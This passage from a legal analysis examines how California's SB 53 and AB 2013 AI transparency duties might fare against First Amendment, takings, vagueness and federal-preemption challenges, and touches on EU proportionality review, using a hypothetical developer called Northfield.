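| The remaining risk is acceptable because the benefits are greater | Strict scrutiny is a real possibility; most vulnerable | A value judgment on a disputed question |

A developer would probably still have to report the date of an incident, because governments routinely require factual filings about workplace accidents, taxes and dangerous products. The date is harder to describe as information for a buyer, though, because an incident report goes only to officials, while customers can read a public document.

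A risk rating becomes more factual if the law requires the company to answer a narrower question. Northfield can use its logs to answer yes or no to whether any result exceeded a threshold in its framework, but saying how dangerous the model is requires a forecast. The state could defend even the forecast by pointing out that Northfield is assessing its own product, whereas the climate law made companies predict politics and the weather. Northfield would reply that people disagree sharply about AI risk too.

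SB 53 comes closest to the last item when it requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework. The state could argue that it imposes no opinion on the developer, which chooses its own thresholds and reasons. That argument helps the state, but X won its case even though it could also choose its own definitions of hate speech.

SB 53's purpose also makes its duties harder to defend as commercial disclosures, because courts apply that label more readily when a disclosure serves consumers. AB 2013 helps customers choose a product, while SB 53 mainly informs officials and the public about disasters that could harm people who never bought one. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the institute's brief in that case, argues that people need transparency "as both consumers and citizens". California could reply that a hospital choosing a model also cares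 whether it is safe.

The state would also need evidence. In *Sanchez*, the court relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. It rejected California's claim that the law prevented misleading speech, because the record didn't support it. Nobody has comparable figures for AI safety reports, so documented cases of system cards that contradict test logs would help the state's lawyers.

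SB 53's ban on misleading statements raises a different question because it punishes speech instead of compelling it. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so the ban is fairly safe from challenge when applied to a system card, but less safe when applied to an executive's interview about the future of AI. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, which shows that false statements outside commerce can have some protection.

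### Why the trade-secret claim is weaker against SB 53

AB 2013 has no express exception for trade secrets, but SB 53 lets developers redact them. Sokhansanj calls SB 53's protections a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a takings claim.

Timing also affects whether a company can claim that a disclosure duty takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the federal government's plan to disclose its safety data. The Supreme Court held that the company could have a takings claim for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after the law changed. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so the developer knows about the duty before the release.

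A stricter data schedule could revive the claim if it removed the right to redact. Disclosing the number of attempts in a test is unlikely to help a competitor, but disclosing a detailed testing method might. If developers could mark a field "withheld" and give the regulator a fuller copy, they would keep most of the protection.

### When a duty is too vague

Under the due process clause, a law must give people fair notice of what it requires and must not let officials enforce it however they like. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local rule that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation and in laws with civil penalties, but less when a law threatens free speech.

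Under those factors, courts may tolerate more vagueness in SB 53 because it imposes civil penalties on wealthy companies with legal departments, but less because it regulates what they say. A company whose conduct clearly breaks a law generally can't argue that the law is unclear for others. If Northfield published no transparency report for an entirely new model, it couldn't defend itself by arguing that "substantially modified" is vague.

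The phrase "materially false or misleading" is probably clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge, because courts have interpreted similar words for decades. The duty to report deception that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" is more vulnerable, since no test or case law establishes how large the increase must be.

Lawmakers have several ways to reduce the danger:

- **Definitions.** A law could define "discovering" an incident as the moment when safety staff know the facts that make it reportable. The drawback is that precise definitions can miss new kinds of incident.
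- **A good-faith exception.** A company that honestly and reasonably tried to comply has less reason to complain of a trap. SB 53's exception covers false statements but not noncompliant documents, although the undefined word "summary" makes it most useful there. Extending it would make violations harder to prove.
- **Regulations.** In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on brief indecency after the broadcasts. New York's office can explain its interpretation before anyone faces a penalty, but California's has no general power to do so.
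- **A warning before penalties.** An official could tell Northfield which passage is missing and give it 30 days to add it. After that, Northfield could hardly claim that it didn't know what the law required.

Warnings work best for incomplete documents. If warnings also covered false statements, a developer could mislead the public until someone noticed, then correct the page without penalty.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

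Congress can override state AI laws by statute, even if those laws are clear and respect free speech. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) reports that congressional leaders proposed a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, but the proposal failed in July. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in a defense bill.

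In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether state AI laws might prevent companies from providing telecommunications services, which federal law forbids states to do. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI. The case against blocking SB 53 on this ground looks strong, since publishing a safety report doesn't prevent a company from providing telecommunications services.

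President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and tied some federal broadband funding to the issue. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

A federal lawsuit would need a basis in an existing statute or the Constitution. Challengers could argue that the duties unduly burden interstate commerce, as business groups argued against the climate laws. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's animal-welfare rules for pork, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

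By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law to replace the state acts, and the FRONTIER Act was still pending.

### The European questions

EU law also protects freedom of expression, property and the freedom to conduct a business. But disputes over disclosure usually depend on whether the duty is proportionate, meaning that it suits its purpose, goes no further than necessary, and imposes a burden that its benefits justify.

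The General Court of the EU applied this approach in November 2025, when it dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation under the Digital Services Act. Amazon had objected to duties that included keeping a public advertising archive. The court accepted that the duties interfered with the company's rights but found the interference justified.

Trade secrets affect who may see information more than whether a developer must supply it. The AI Act requires officials to keep business secrets confidential, so Northfield can't refuse to give the Commission its biology results merely because a competitor would want them. It could still argue that a particular request asks for too much, such as a demand for every message its staff had sent over five years. A request for every biological evaluation of one model would be easy to defend.
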